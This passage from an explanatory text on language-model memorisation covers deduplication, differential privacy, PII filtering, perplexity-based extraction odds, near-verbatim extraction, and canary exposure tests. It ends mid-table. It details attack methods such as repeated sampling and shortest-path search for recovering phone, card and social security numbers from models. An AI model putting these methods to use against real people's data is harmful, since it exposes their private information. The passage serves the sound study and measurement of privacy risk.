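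Kandpal and colleagues compared a model trained on the original data with one trained on data deduplicated by the exact method. In a million samples from each, they found 1,427,212 distinct 400-character training sequences from the first model and 68,090 from the second, a reduction of about 95%. This is strong evidence that repetition causes most of the copying that models do without a prompt. Deduplication also has almost no effect on model quality, which is unusual for a privacy measure.

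Deduplication is less effective for the most heavily repeated text. In *Quantifying Memorization*, Carlini and colleagues prompted the same models with prefixes. For sequences that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, exact deduplication cut the share they could extract from 3.6% to 1.2%. Above about 100 occurrences, it made no difference. They suspect that the filters missed enough slightly different copies for the model to memorise the text anyway.

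Deduplication can also miss private strings simply because they are short. A phone number has far fewer than 50 tokens, so the exact method does not remove it if the surrounding text differs from page to page. The near-duplicate method does not help either, because it compares whole documents. A person's number could therefore remain on a hundred otherwise unrelated pages.

Deduplication still leaves one copy of each passage, which the model sees again on every pass through the data. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a second epoch raised the copied share from 0.189% to 0.264% in one deduplicated model and from 0.138% to 0.168% in the other. The small network in *The Secret Sharer* also memorised text from a single copy, and Pythia memorised some passages that occurred five times or fewer. Lee and colleagues point out that deduplication is no substitute for keeping bank passwords and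 medical records out of the data.

### Remedies for overfitting

The training curves described earlier suggest that overfitting does not cause memorisation, so the standard remedies for overfitting may do little to reduce memorisation. Carlini and colleagues tried three of these remedies on their small network in *The Secret Sharer*.

The first was weight decay, which adds a penalty for complexity to the loss. They trained on only 5% of the data so that the network would overfit without regularisation. Weight decay improved its predictions on new text but had no effect on the canary's exposure. Next they tried dropout, which switches off random units in the network during training, and trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates. At rates low enough to preserve accuracy, they found no significant reduction in memorisation. The third was quantisation, which stores weights at lower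 precision and left the canary extractable.

Other training choices can greatly affect memorisation. The researchers inserted a canary five times into the training data for a larger model and trained many versions with different settings. Some versions had much lower exposure than others with similar accuracy. Accuracy and exposure were only weakly correlated, so a developer who looks only at test loss could easily choose a version that memorises more than necessary.

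### Limiting the effect of one record

Differential privacy limits how much any single record in the training data can change the model. The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure A satisfies it if, for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Let S be the set of models that would reveal a particular phone number. Under the inequality, including the record with that number in the training data can multiply the chance of getting such a model by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance δ. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives a stronger guarantee.

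The usual way to achieve this changes the ordinary training step:

1. The software computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
2. It shortens ("clips") any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C. For record j, the clipped gradient is

$$\bar g_j=g_j\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_j\rVert}\right)$$

3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the number of records, m:

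$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar g_j+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

4. It updates the weights with this noisy average. A separate calculation adds up the privacy cost of all the steps to give ε.

A surprising phone number can produce a large gradient. Clipping caps its influence, and the noise then hides most of what remains of it. The model still learns grammar and common facts because many records push the weights in similar directions, while the random noise partly cancels out over many steps. Large batches help because the same amount of noise is spread over more records.

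Carlini and colleagues trained their small network this way in *The Secret Sharer*, with one canary in the data. These are some of their results:

| Training method | ε | Test loss | Canary exposure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no guarantee | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

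A random sequence that was never in the data typically has an exposure of about 1, so the private models barely memorised the canary. Their test loss was 8% to 44% higher than the ordinary model's, but poorer learning alone does not seem to explain the reduced memorisation. An ordinary network trained with a weaker algorithm had a test loss of 1.86, worse than any in the table, and its canary still had an exposure of 9.5.

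In the row with a privacy budget of one billion, clipping and a little noise were enough to prevent extraction in this test, even though a budget that large guarantees nothing in practice. This supports the idea that a model memorises a rare string because a single record can change its weights a lot, but a test with one canary cannot rule out leaks that a better attack would find.

Training a modern language model with differential privacy takes a lot of computing power. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2025, was at that time the largest open-weight language model trained this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports batches of about 518,000 sequences and a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2, with δ no larger than about one in nine billion. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, training on any one sequence can make a given outcome at most about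 7.4 times as likely, ignoring δ.

When prompted with 50-token prefixes from about a million samples of its training data, the model reproduced none of the 50-token suffixes that followed, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison showed some memorisation.

The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If someone's phone number occurs in seven sequences, the factor of 7.4 applies seven times, which gives a limit of about 1.2 million. Actual leakage may be far below this, but a limit this high guarantees little. The data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences separately. This is why Kandpal and colleagues argue that developers still need to remove duplicates when they use differential privacy.

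VaultGemma performs substantially worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On a test of easy school science questions, VaultGemma scored 52%, compared with 71% for Gemma 3 1B and 51% for GPT-2, which dates from 2019. On trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11%, Gemma 3 1B scored 40% and GPT-2 scored 6%. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. But a large loss on trivia is expected under the long-tail theory, because limiting the influence of single records also makes it hard to learn facts that few records mention.

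*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of longer answers from the same three models. Across three sets of topics, VaultGemma's average scores ranged from 22% to 43%, and Gemma 3's from 27% to 52%. VaultGemma scored clearly higher than GPT-2 on two sets and about the same on the third.

### Filtering out personal information

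Developers can also try to remove personal information before training. Google did this for VaultGemma, in addition to using differential privacy. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds personal information in text and masks it.

No filter catches every secret in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues warn that lists of forbidden patterns miss unfamiliar formats and typing errors. They also tried to detect secrets automatically by training two models on separate parts of the data and deleting any sentence if the models gave it different perplexities, expecting that only one model would have memorised a secret that occurred once. The method missed some secrets, and it cannot work reliably when both parts contain the same one.

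Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* using fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They took email addresses from the public emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and inserted each address once into encyclopedia text. After fine-tuning the largest version of GPT-2 on this text, they gave it 25,000 short prompts from the web and recorded every training address the model produced.

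They then deleted those addresses from the dataset, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again and reused the same prompts, which produced different addresses. The prompts stopped producing addresses after four rounds of deletion and retraining.

Training runs normally vary, so the researchers also trained five new models without deleting anything. In all five trials, the models with deletions revealed more distinct addresses than these controls did. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had the same effect.

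The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the first model, close to that of the addresses extracted from it. Addresses that were never extracted had higher perplexity. Borkar and colleagues conclude that the newly exposed addresses had been close to the threshold for extraction all along. Greedy decoding gives only one output per prompt, so removing the most likely address may have let the next most likely one appear.

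Adding more people's addresses to the training data can also increase the risk. The researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. Using top-k sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half the set and 283 from the model trained on the full set. The addresses in the smallest dataset, which every model was trained on, became up to about 7.5 times as easy to extract, so the new addresses did not account for the whole increase.

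Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that became extractable only after further training on other text. When they removed later passages that contained matching names and repeated that part of the training, all but 10 of the addresses remained unextractable. This weakens the case for protecting sensitive data by placing it early in training, because an address that seems safe at one point can become extractable later.

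These experiments cover only email addresses and fine-tuning, where a string's frequency predicts leakage less well than it does in pretraining. Email addresses also share many first names and domains, so one address may help a model recall another more than one random account number would help it recall another. Still, the deletion experiment used full retraining, the most thorough way to remove someone's data. A developer who removes one person's address should therefore test whether the new model reveals anyone else's.

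## Why does low perplexity mean that a passage can be extracted?

The email addresses that surfaced after Borkar and colleagues deleted others already had low perplexity before anyone extracted them. Their low perplexity made them more likely to surface, because a passage's perplexity and length together determine the probability that the model will output it.

### From perplexity to a number of attempts

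Suppose an attacker gives a model the prefix of a passage and samples from the model's own probabilities, with no top-k cut-off and a temperature of 1. Perplexity averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, so undoing the average gives back their product, which is the chance of getting the exact suffix. For a suffix z of L tokens with perplexity P, measured given the prefix, the generation probability is

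$$p_z=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\Pr(z_i\mid \text{prefix},z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})=P^{-L}$$

If every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt, the chance of failing n times in a row is $(1-p_z)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

For a suffix of 50 tokens, the two formulas give these odds:

| Perplexity of the suffix | Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
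|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 1.05 | 0.087 | 33 |
| 1.1 | 0.0085 | about 350 |
| 1.2 | 0.00011 | about 27,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1.9 billion |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |

A perplexity of 2 is very low for ordinary prose, but it corresponds to an average probability of one half per token, so an attacker has only about a 1 in 10^15 chance of sampling a 50-token passage in one attempt. Cooper and colleagues show in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a model can memorise a passage and still give it a probability too low for anyone ever to sample it.

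A second paper from an overlapping team, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), calculates that a 1 in 1,000 chance of generating a 50-token suffix requires an average token probability of about 0.87 (a geometric mean), which is a perplexity of 1.15. At most three of the tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1, even if the model is certain of all the others. At most nine can be something other than the model's first choice, because a second choice never has a probability above one half.

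An attacker can extract short secrets at much higher perplexities. A ten-digit phone number with one token per digit and a perplexity of 2 appears about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas guessing digits at random would succeed once in ten billion. A four-token secret appears about as often at a perplexity of 5.6. So no single perplexity value separates the passages an attacker can extract from those they cannot.

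Perplexity converts exactly to the probability of generating a suffix under plain sampling, but other decoding methods change the token probabilities. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 50 positions, with one alternative at 0.1. Plain sampling produces the whole suffix about 0.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of each right token rises to nearly 0.99, and the suffix is produced 54% of the time. Top-k sampling also makes the tokens it keeps more likely, but if any token of the suffix is not among the k most likely at its position, the model cannot produce the suffix.

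### How a page's average hides a secret

A document can have an ordinary perplexity and still contain a line that is easy to extract. Take a 200-token web page that ends with a 12-token contact line. The model has memorised the line, which has a perplexity of 1.1 given the text before it, and the other 188 tokens have a perplexity of 8. The perplexity of the whole page is

$$\exp\left(\frac{188\ln 8+12\ln 1.1}{200}\right)\approx 7.1$$

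If the model had not memorised the line, and the line had been as hard to predict as everything else, the figure would have been 8. Nobody would notice the difference between 7.1 and 8, because pages vary by far more than that.

An attacker who supplies the text leading up to the contact line, which has a perplexity of 1.1, gets the line with probability $1.1^{-12}$, or about 32%. Eight attempts give a 95% chance of getting it at least once. At a perplexity of 8, the chance per attempt would be about 1 in 70 billion. The chance that the model writes the entire page without a prompt is around 10⁻¹⁷⁰, so searching its output only for complete copies of the page would find nothing.

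Later tokens in a suffix are often easier to predict because the model has more of the passage to go on. Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found that the later tokens of a target could be up to ten times as easy to extract as the earlier ones. A suffix that starts with a few hard-to-predict words and ends with a phone number may have a tiny overall probability, but a prompt that includes those words could make the model output the number. Anyone checking a document for private details therefore has to score each detail separately, given the text before it.

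### Extraction as a matter of odds

The usual greedy test gives one answer per passage, yes or no. Hayes and colleagues replaced it with a definition that has two adjustable numbers. A suffix is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts with its prefix have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once. Rearranging the formula for repeated attempts gives the number needed:

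$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

Here p_z is the chance of success in one attempt, and p is the overall chance of success that the tester requires to count the passage as extracted. The greedy test is the special case where n and p are both 1.

The example from Pythia 12B shows how the definition works. Greedy decoding missed the passage, but top-k sampling produced it 16.2% of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is just over 50% in four attempts, 95% in 17 and 99.9% in 40. The true passage was also more probable as a whole than the text that greedy decoding produced.

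In another of their examples, the prefix came from an encyclopedia entry about a handball player. Greedy decoding continued it with the wrong Olympic Games, 1984 instead of 1988. Top-k sampling produced the true text 9% of the time. Such mistakes matter for personal information because the one token that greedy decoding gets wrong may be the detail an attacker wants.

Greedy decoding can also make a passage look easier to extract than it is. In the earlier example with a probability of 0.9 at every position, the right token is always the most likely one, so greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time. A user whose chatbot uses plain sampling would see the suffix about once in 200 attempts.

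The tester can compute p_z without sampling. They run the prefix and the true suffix through the model together and record the probability of each suffix token given the tokens before it. They then adjust these probabilities for the decoding method and multiply them. This takes one pass, about as much work as a single greedy test, and it can measure a chance of one in a billion, which is too small to estimate by generating text.

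Hayes and colleagues checked the shortcut on 250 encyclopedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each with Pythia 6.9B. The passages appeared about as often as the formula predicted. A tester can also use the recorded probabilities to try other divisions between prefix and suffix, or other values of k and the temperature, without running the model again.

One pass is enough because an ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can reach a given suffix in only one way. Diffusion language models, a newer kind, start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. The order can vary, and the chance of recovering a passage depends on it. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that chance by averaging over many random orders.

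### What the Enron emails show

Hayes and colleagues tested their definition on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. They used the first 50 tokens of each email as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the suffixes from Pythia 2.8B, while top-k sampling with k = 40 extracted up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and up to 16.07%.

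The maximum is the rate an attacker would reach with unlimited attempts. It counts every email whose suffix stays within the model's 40 most likely tokens at each position, however unlikely the whole suffix is. Under plain sampling, where every token has a nonzero probability, the maximum would be 100%. It is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could recover in practice.

Two later studies used Enron emails and top-k sampling in the same way but counted only suffixes whose probability was above a fixed threshold. They are *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's software for testing models for privacy leaks, and Cooper and colleagues' paper on near-verbatim extraction.

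| Study | Model | Greedy decoding | Top-k sampling | Chance per attempt needed to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | anything above zero |
| Hayes and colleagues | Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | anything above zero |
| Cooper and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | 1.81% | 3.53% | at least 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooper and colleagues | Pythia 12B | 3.84% | 6.52% | at least 1 in 1,000 |
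| Melis and colleagues | Pythia 12B | 4.5% | 6.8% | more than 1 in 100 |
| Melis and colleagues | Pythia 12B | 4.5% | 1.4% | more than 1 in 2 |

With unlimited attempts, sampling can extract five to seven times as many emails as greedy decoding. It extracts not quite twice as many if we count only emails with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being generated on each attempt. At that threshold, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of extracting a given email. The smaller ratio is the better estimate of what greedy tests miss in practice.

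Tiwari and Suh got a similar result with other models and text. They tested Meta's Llama and OPT models and counted a passage as leaked once its expected number of appearances across all attempts reached one, which gives at least about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. In nearly all their comparisons, sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 20 attempts. After 30 attempts per passage, sampling had leaked up to 2.14 times as many passages as greedy decoding.

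The greedy rates for Pythia 12B range from 3.07% to 4.5% across the three studies, although all three use the same model and email collection. Melis and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to how researchers clean and select the emails. Cooper and colleagues point out that the collection contains many duplicates, which the Pile keeps, so these percentages are weak evidence about text that occurs only once.

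Greedy tests can even rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size. But in experiments by Hayes and colleagues, GPT-Neo leaked more emails under sampling at every number of attempts they compared.

On average, more text can be extracted with larger models and longer prompts, but Tiwari and Suh found that 30–32% of their passages were easier to extract from a smaller model, and 33–42% were easier with a shorter prefix. A smaller model is therefore not necessarily safer for a particular person whose details are in the training data.

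With enough attempts, a model might also produce an email that wasn't in its training data, by writing plausible English. To find out how often this happens, Hayes and colleagues repeated the procedure with Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from TREC 2007, a collection for testing spam filters. Almost none of these had even a 10% chance of appearing within 50,000 attempts. Within 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of them had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails.

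Some of that 0.3% may have been in the training data after all. Cooper and colleagues read the genuine emails in the collection and found that many were news digests containing whole articles, which had probably entered the training data from the web. They removed these and tested the remaining 2,000 emails on four sizes of Pythia. None had a chance of extraction as high as 1 in 1,000, even allowing for small differences in wording.

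### How many attempts count as a risk?

Hayes and colleagues recommend no values for n and p because the right choice depends on what could leak. A stock phrase is harmless even if the model produces it every second time, whereas even a small chance of leaking personal information may be too much.

Suppose a model outputs somebody's real phone number on average once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise invents a new number each time. After 3,000 attempts, the attacker very probably has the real number, but it is mixed into a list of about 3,000. Hayes and colleagues compare such a list to an anonymity set, a group of records that can conceal the true one. The list gives little protection to a phone number, because the attacker can dial the candidates, or to a card number, because a thief can test it with a small payment.

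The real number may also stand out without any outside check, since it would turn up about three times while the random ones would hardly ever repeat. A medical diagnosis is harder to confirm, because if a model attributes twenty different illnesses to someone over many attempts, a stranger cannot easily tell which is true. The false ones could also do harm.

Luo and colleagues applied this kind of test to personal information. They trained an ordinary language model with 1.1 billion parameters, then trained it further on one pass through the Enron emails. They gave it 3,000 prompts that each led up to an email address and 3,000 that each led up to a phone number. Within 10,000 attempts, 213 addresses had at least an even chance of appearing, and 139 had a 99% chance. Only five phone numbers had at least an even chance, and three had a 99% chance.

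An even chance of success in 10,000 attempts requires a probability of about 1 in 14,000 per attempt. Few users would see an address at those odds, but an automated attack could collect it. A diffusion model of the same size, trained on the same data, reached an even chance for 16 addresses and no phone numbers. Luo and colleagues suggest that its training, which hides random words, makes it worse at learning long unbroken stretches of text.

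For somebody who asks once or twice, greedy rates tend to exaggerate the risk. Melis and colleagues let Pythia 12B continue each Enron prefix once and counted the outputs that contained the true suffix. The rate was 4.9% with greedy decoding and 2% with top-k sampling. Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia 2.8B:

- If a 10% chance of leaking is enough to count, sampling passes the greedy rate after only about three attempts.
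- If the chance has to be at least 50%, it takes more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate.
- If the leak has to be nearly certain (99.9%), it takes more than 169.

Almost no emails were nearly certain to leak in fewer than ten attempts. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by limiting how often a user can repeat a prompt. Hayes and colleagues suggest this as a way to enforce a chosen n. The limit gives less protection to a suffix with a perplexity of 1.01, because the model generates it on the first try more often than not.

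The number of attempts also changes which decoding settings extract the most training data. In the tests on Pythia 2.8B, sampling from only the two most likely tokens extracted more than sampling from the top 40 when the attacker had a single attempt, because it concentrates probability on those two tokens. With more attempts, sampling from the top 40 extracted more, because it can reach passages that contain a less likely token.

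### Near-verbatim extraction

An exact match is a strict requirement. If a model reproduces a private letter with one comma missing, the writer is no better off. Near-verbatim extraction therefore counts every continuation that differs from the true suffix by at most a set number of edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Its probability is the sum over all of them:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon}=\sum_{v:\,d(v,z)\le\varepsilon}\Pr(v\mid\text{prefix})$$

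Here d is the number of edits between a continuation v and the true suffix z, and ε is the largest number allowed. If ε = 0, v must match z exactly.

One scoring pass can no longer measure the total probability, because each variant has its own probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with up to two replaced tokens. Sampling works, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 samples per passage to reliably measure a total probability of 1 in 1,000.

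Their alternative uses beam search, which builds several continuations in parallel. At each step, it extends every partial continuation with its 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. The method then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that fall within the allowed distance. This sum can miss some variants but never exceeds the true total, and it takes about as much computation as 20 samples. The method suits memorised text because the most likely continuations of a memorised prefix tend to be small variations on the true one.

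Counting copies with small differences from the original can greatly raise the measured risk. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix and at least a 71.6% chance of coming within five edits of it. For 6.52% of the Enron emails, Pythia 12B had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an exact copy. That share rose to 7.80% when Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five edits.

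About a fifth of those near-verbatim emails could not be generated exactly with top-k sampling. Their exact suffixes have infinite perplexity under that decoding method, even though the model can output almost the same email. A single unlikely token, such as an unusual space, can therefore make the perplexity high, so a high perplexity does not prove that the rest of the passage is safe.

Counting near misses is less useful for short secrets, because one wrong digit in a phone number connects the caller to someone else, while a letter is still understandable after five edits. Tiwari and Suh tested four-token names of people, places and organisations, using top-k sampling with k = 5. A version with exactly one wrong token was likelier than the correct name in only 5–7% of cases, and one with exactly two wrong tokens in 12–15%. They attribute this to the wrong token becoming part of the context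 for the next one, which usually leads the model away from the rest of the name.

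## How is memorised text told apart from text that is merely predictable?

A model is equally likely to generate a passage of a given low perplexity whether it has memorised the passage or can simply guess it. As the example of "Mary had a little lamb" showed, a low perplexity does not mean that a text was in the training data. To show that a model has memorised a passage, a researcher has to estimate the perplexity the passage would have had if the model had never seen it.

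Researchers compare a passage with similar text that the model has certainly not trained on, because retraining the model without the passage is usually too expensive.

### Canaries and exposure

The comparison is simplest when the text is random. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data. Each canary had a fixed format with gaps filled at random, such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. Any other nine digits would have fitted equally well, so a model that has not memorised the canary should not systematically assign it a higher probability than the alternatives.

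After training, the researcher computes the log-perplexity of every possible version and sorts them from most to least likely. The canary's position in this list is its rank. For the planted number from the earlier example, 281265017, the list began like this:

| Number in the sentence | Log-perplexity (bits) |
|---|---|
| 281265017 (planted) | 14.63 |
| 281265117 | 18.56 |
| 281265011 | 19.01 |
| 286265117 | 20.65 |

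Out of a billion possible numbers, the model assigned the planted one the highest probability. Its log-perplexity was 3.93 bits lower than the runner-up's, which makes it about 15 times as likely (2^3.93). The runners-up are mostly slight variations on it, which also suggests that the model had learned this particular number. If the model had learned only that nine digits come next, the digits alone would have had a log-perplexity of about 29.9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a billion.

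Exposure measures how much work the model saves someone who is trying to guess the secret. Suppose there are R possible versions. Without the model, a person guessing in random order needs about R/2 guesses on average. With the model, they can try the versions in order of likelihood, and the number of guesses they need is the canary's rank. The logarithm of the saving is

$$\log_2\frac{R/2}{\text{rank}}=\log_2 R-\log_2 \text{rank}-1$$

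Carlini and colleagues drop the constant to get the final definition:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 R-\log_2 \text{rank}$$

The number in the table has an exposure of 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits, the highest possible for nine digits. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9 bits. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1 bit.

A canary with an exposure of 10 bits ranks in the top 1,024th of its alternatives, however many there are. Whether an attacker can find it depends on that number, because the top 1,024th of a billion alternatives still contains about a million. In another experiment, the canary was eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735, so it needed an exposure of 144 bits to rank first.

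A canary can rank first and still be hard to see in the model's output. After "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, but the planted number starts with 2, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. Exposure therefore estimates what a determined attacker could learn from the model's probabilities, which is much more than an ordinary user would notice.

### Does high exposure mean that an attacker can find the secret?

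An attacker could score every possible number and take the most likely one, but this quickly becomes impractical. Carlini and colleagues estimated that trying every 16-digit card number would take 4,100 years on a single graphics processor, so they used a shortest-path search instead.

The search builds the number one digit at a time. Each digit has a score in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, and the scores in a complete string add up to its log-perplexity. At every step, the search extends whichever partial string has the lowest total so far. It may begin with 0, the most likely first digit, but go back and try 2 if every digit that could follow 0 is unlikely. The first complete string to have the lowest total among all the strings still being considered is the most likely string overall. For a fully memorised nine-digit canary, this took about 100,000 queries instead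 of a billion.

The researchers then trained many models to the same test accuracy, varying the training method and how often they planted the canary. Each canary had about 2^30 alternatives. The search always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31 bits.

Both figures are above the theoretical maximum of 30 because the researchers estimated exposure from a sample. They scored some of the alternatives, fitted a smooth curve to the scores, and used it to estimate what fraction of all alternatives would score better than the canary. If the canary scores much better than the sampled alternatives, the estimated fraction can be smaller than one in 2^30, which gives an exposure above 30 bits.

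Planted text might be unusually easy to memorise, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that people had really written. Some Enron employees had sent card numbers or social security numbers by email. For each employee who had sent at least one, the researchers trained a small model on that person's emails, and then estimated the exposure of ten secrets. The positions in this table follow from the exposures if every digit could take any value:

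| Secret | Estimated exposure (bits) | Approximate position | Extracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 52 | 2nd | yes |
| Card number | 48 | 35th | yes |
| Card number | 36 | 150,000th | no |
| Card number | 29 | 19 millionth | no |
| Social security number | 32 | 1st | yes |
| Social security number | 22 | 240th | no |
| Social security number | 16 | 15,000th | no |
| Social security number (two) | 13 | 120,000th | no |
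| Social security number | 10 | 1 millionth | no |

The search extracted three of the ten secrets. The estimated ranks are rough because they depend on the fitted curve, which is probably why the search found a card number with an estimated rank of 35th. All ten secrets ranked in about the top thousandth of their alternatives, so the models had memorised something about each. The social security number ranked about 240th counts as a failure in this test, but a thief who could check the few hundred top-ranked numbers would find it.

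The test of Google's Smart Compose, a model trained on the emails of millions of people, gave a more reassuring result. The researchers planted each canary between 1 and 10,000 times. The canaries were phrases of five or seven words, with one or three random words in the middle. The rarest had negligible exposure, and those planted 10,000 times reached only 10 bits, which matched the least exposed Enron secret. An exposure of 10 bits places a canary in about the top thousandth of possible phrases. If the vocabulary had 20,000 words, there would be 8 trillion ways to choose three of them, so the top thousandth would still contain 8 billion phrases.

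These results also depend on the choice of canary. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a small OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and compared types of canary as one of ten simultaneous experiments. The model memorised rare-token canaries most easily and random-token canaries least easily. Planting a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled its measured risk. A developer who wants to know the worst case should therefore use strange canaries, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, but the result will exaggerate the risk to ordinary sentences.

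### Exposure as a false-positive rate

A rank among unseen alternatives can also tell a tester how often a memorisation test would be wrong. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, works this out for canaries that a researcher compares with a set of held-out random strings. Suppose the tester claims memorisation for any string whose loss is lower than a particular canary's. If one in 1,000 held-out strings also has a lower loss, the false-positive rate is 0.1%, and the canary's exposure is log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. In general,

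$$\text{exposure}\approx\log_2\frac{1}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

If a model has memorised nothing, its canaries land at random positions in the list. Half will have an exposure above 1 bit, and a quarter will be above 2 bits. The average will be about 1.44 bits, because the logarithm gives extra weight to canaries near the top. An average exposure of 1.4 bits is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

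Jagielski also uses exposure to check claims of differential privacy. A privacy budget of ε limits the ratio of a test's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate to $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the median canary has an exposure of 4 bits, a test with a cut-off of 4 bits catches half the canaries and wrongly flags one in 16 held-out strings. The ratio is 8, so ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.1. Unless this result is due to sampling error, a developer who promised a budget of 1 has made a mistake. If each canary occurs several times in the training data, the tester divides the lower bound on ε by the number of copies.

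### Matched comparisons for ordinary text

Canaries only help someone who can plant them before training. Exposure also needs a list of equally plausible alternatives, which is easy to write for a card number but impossible for a letter. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replace the list with a sample of comparable passages the model has never seen, which they call controls.

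The test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses the passages to test (the candidates), and collects N controls from the same kind of source, with the same format and length.
2. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, α, before looking at any scores.
3. Every candidate and control goes through the same procedure. Its score might be the probability that the model generates its suffix when given its prefix.
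4. For each candidate, the tester computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

5. If this value is no larger than α, the tester claims that the model has memorised the candidate.

The quantity in step 4, called a conformal p-value, is the candidate's rank, counting ties against it, divided by the size of the whole group, including the candidate. If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Its negative base-2 logarithm is 7.6 bits, the same as the exposure for fifth place out of 1,000. Both measures are based on ranking a text against unseen alternatives, which are other ways of filling the gaps for a canary and other people's letters or other encyclopedia entries for a candidate.

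The tester can apply the rule as a threshold. With 5,000 controls and an α of 0.1%, a candidate passes if it scores higher than the fifth-best control. The false-positive rate is then at most 5/5,001, because an unseen candidate of the same kind as the controls is equally likely to land in any of the 5,001 positions in the ranking. This holds however the scores are distributed. With N controls, the lowest false-positive rate a tester can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so stronger claims need more controls.

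The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the tester could draw, and an unlucky set can give a higher false positive rate. For this example, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true rate is at most 0.18% for 95% of possible sets. The guarantee also applies to one candidate at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages should expect to flag about five wrongly. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt might have given it a higher score.

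The controls have to go through the same procedure as the candidates because some procedures can make a model produce almost anything. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed that a model has memorised a sentence if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly relaxed version of this test to Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The model could not have memorised Brunson's remark, so passing the test does not show that it memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

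### Why short matches are weak evidence

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and the controls were 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or the next 50.

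| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
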